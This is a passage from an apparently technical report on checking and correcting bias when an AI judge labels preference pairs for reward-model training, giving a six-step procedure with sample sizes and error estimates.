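Norman and colleagues found that judges have become much better at finding the correct answer to questions where it can be checked, so this case is becoming more common on such questions. A developer may therefore need different targets for different prompts: the choices of the assistant's future users for tone or style, and a checked answer for facts, mathematics and code, whether a person or a machine checks it.

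People with better tools can supply such labels, as the annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* did. The project's later machine labellers included models that could search the web. But if annotators consult the same model used as the judge, they may copy its mistakes. The agreement rate then rises and the measured bias falls, even though the labels have not improved.

### Checks on a double-labelled sample

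A developer can answer most of these questions with a few hundred pairs. The order of the checks matters because an early result can make later ones unnecessary.

1. **Draw the sample.** Take pairs at random from the data that will train the reward model, and add extra pairs where bias seems likely, keeping a record of how likely each pair was to be chosen. Two people should label each pair independently. The judge should label it twice, with the order of the responses drawn at random each time. Give people and judge the same instructions, as the Skywork developers did, so that a difference in wording doesn't look like a difference in preference.

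2. **Check the target.** For questions with a checkable answer, ask an expert to settle about 100 disagreements without knowing which label came from the machine. If the expert sides with the machine on 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, and correcting towards these annotators would do harm. Better human labels have to come first.

3. **Separate bias from ordinary variation.** Calculate (H + M)/2 − C from the agreement rates, as described earlier. This estimates the average squared difference between human and machine preference probabilities. With 400 pairs, it is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way, so it reliably detects only typical differences above about 0.2. A result near zero means that any remaining bias is small or confined to a few pairs.

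4. **Look for a direction.** Compare how often people and the judge choose the longer response, the first response, or the response from a particular model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates separately for different groups of outputs, because an average can hide uneven performance. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of pairs, 200 pairs with very different lengths give a standard error of 3.5 points, enough to detect a bias like the 9.1 points that Mikhailov and colleagues found. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 7 points. Testing many features will produce some false alarms, so confirm any finding on new pairs.

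5. **Match the correction to the use.** If no feature stands out and the developer needs only the better of two responses, stop here. If the size of the rewards matters, estimate a flip rate from the agreement rates and use weights or a corrected loss. If the judge favours a feature, collect more human labels on the affected pairs and use residual correction.

6. **Test the correction against simple alternatives.** Train one reward model on the human labels alone, one on pooled labels with extra weight on the human ones, and one with the chosen correction. Compare them on human labels that played no part in training or tuning. Measure the loss as well as the accuracy, since shrunken reward gaps can leave the accuracy unchanged. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a gain of one or two points, like some of those from ABC-Align, could easily be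 due to chance.
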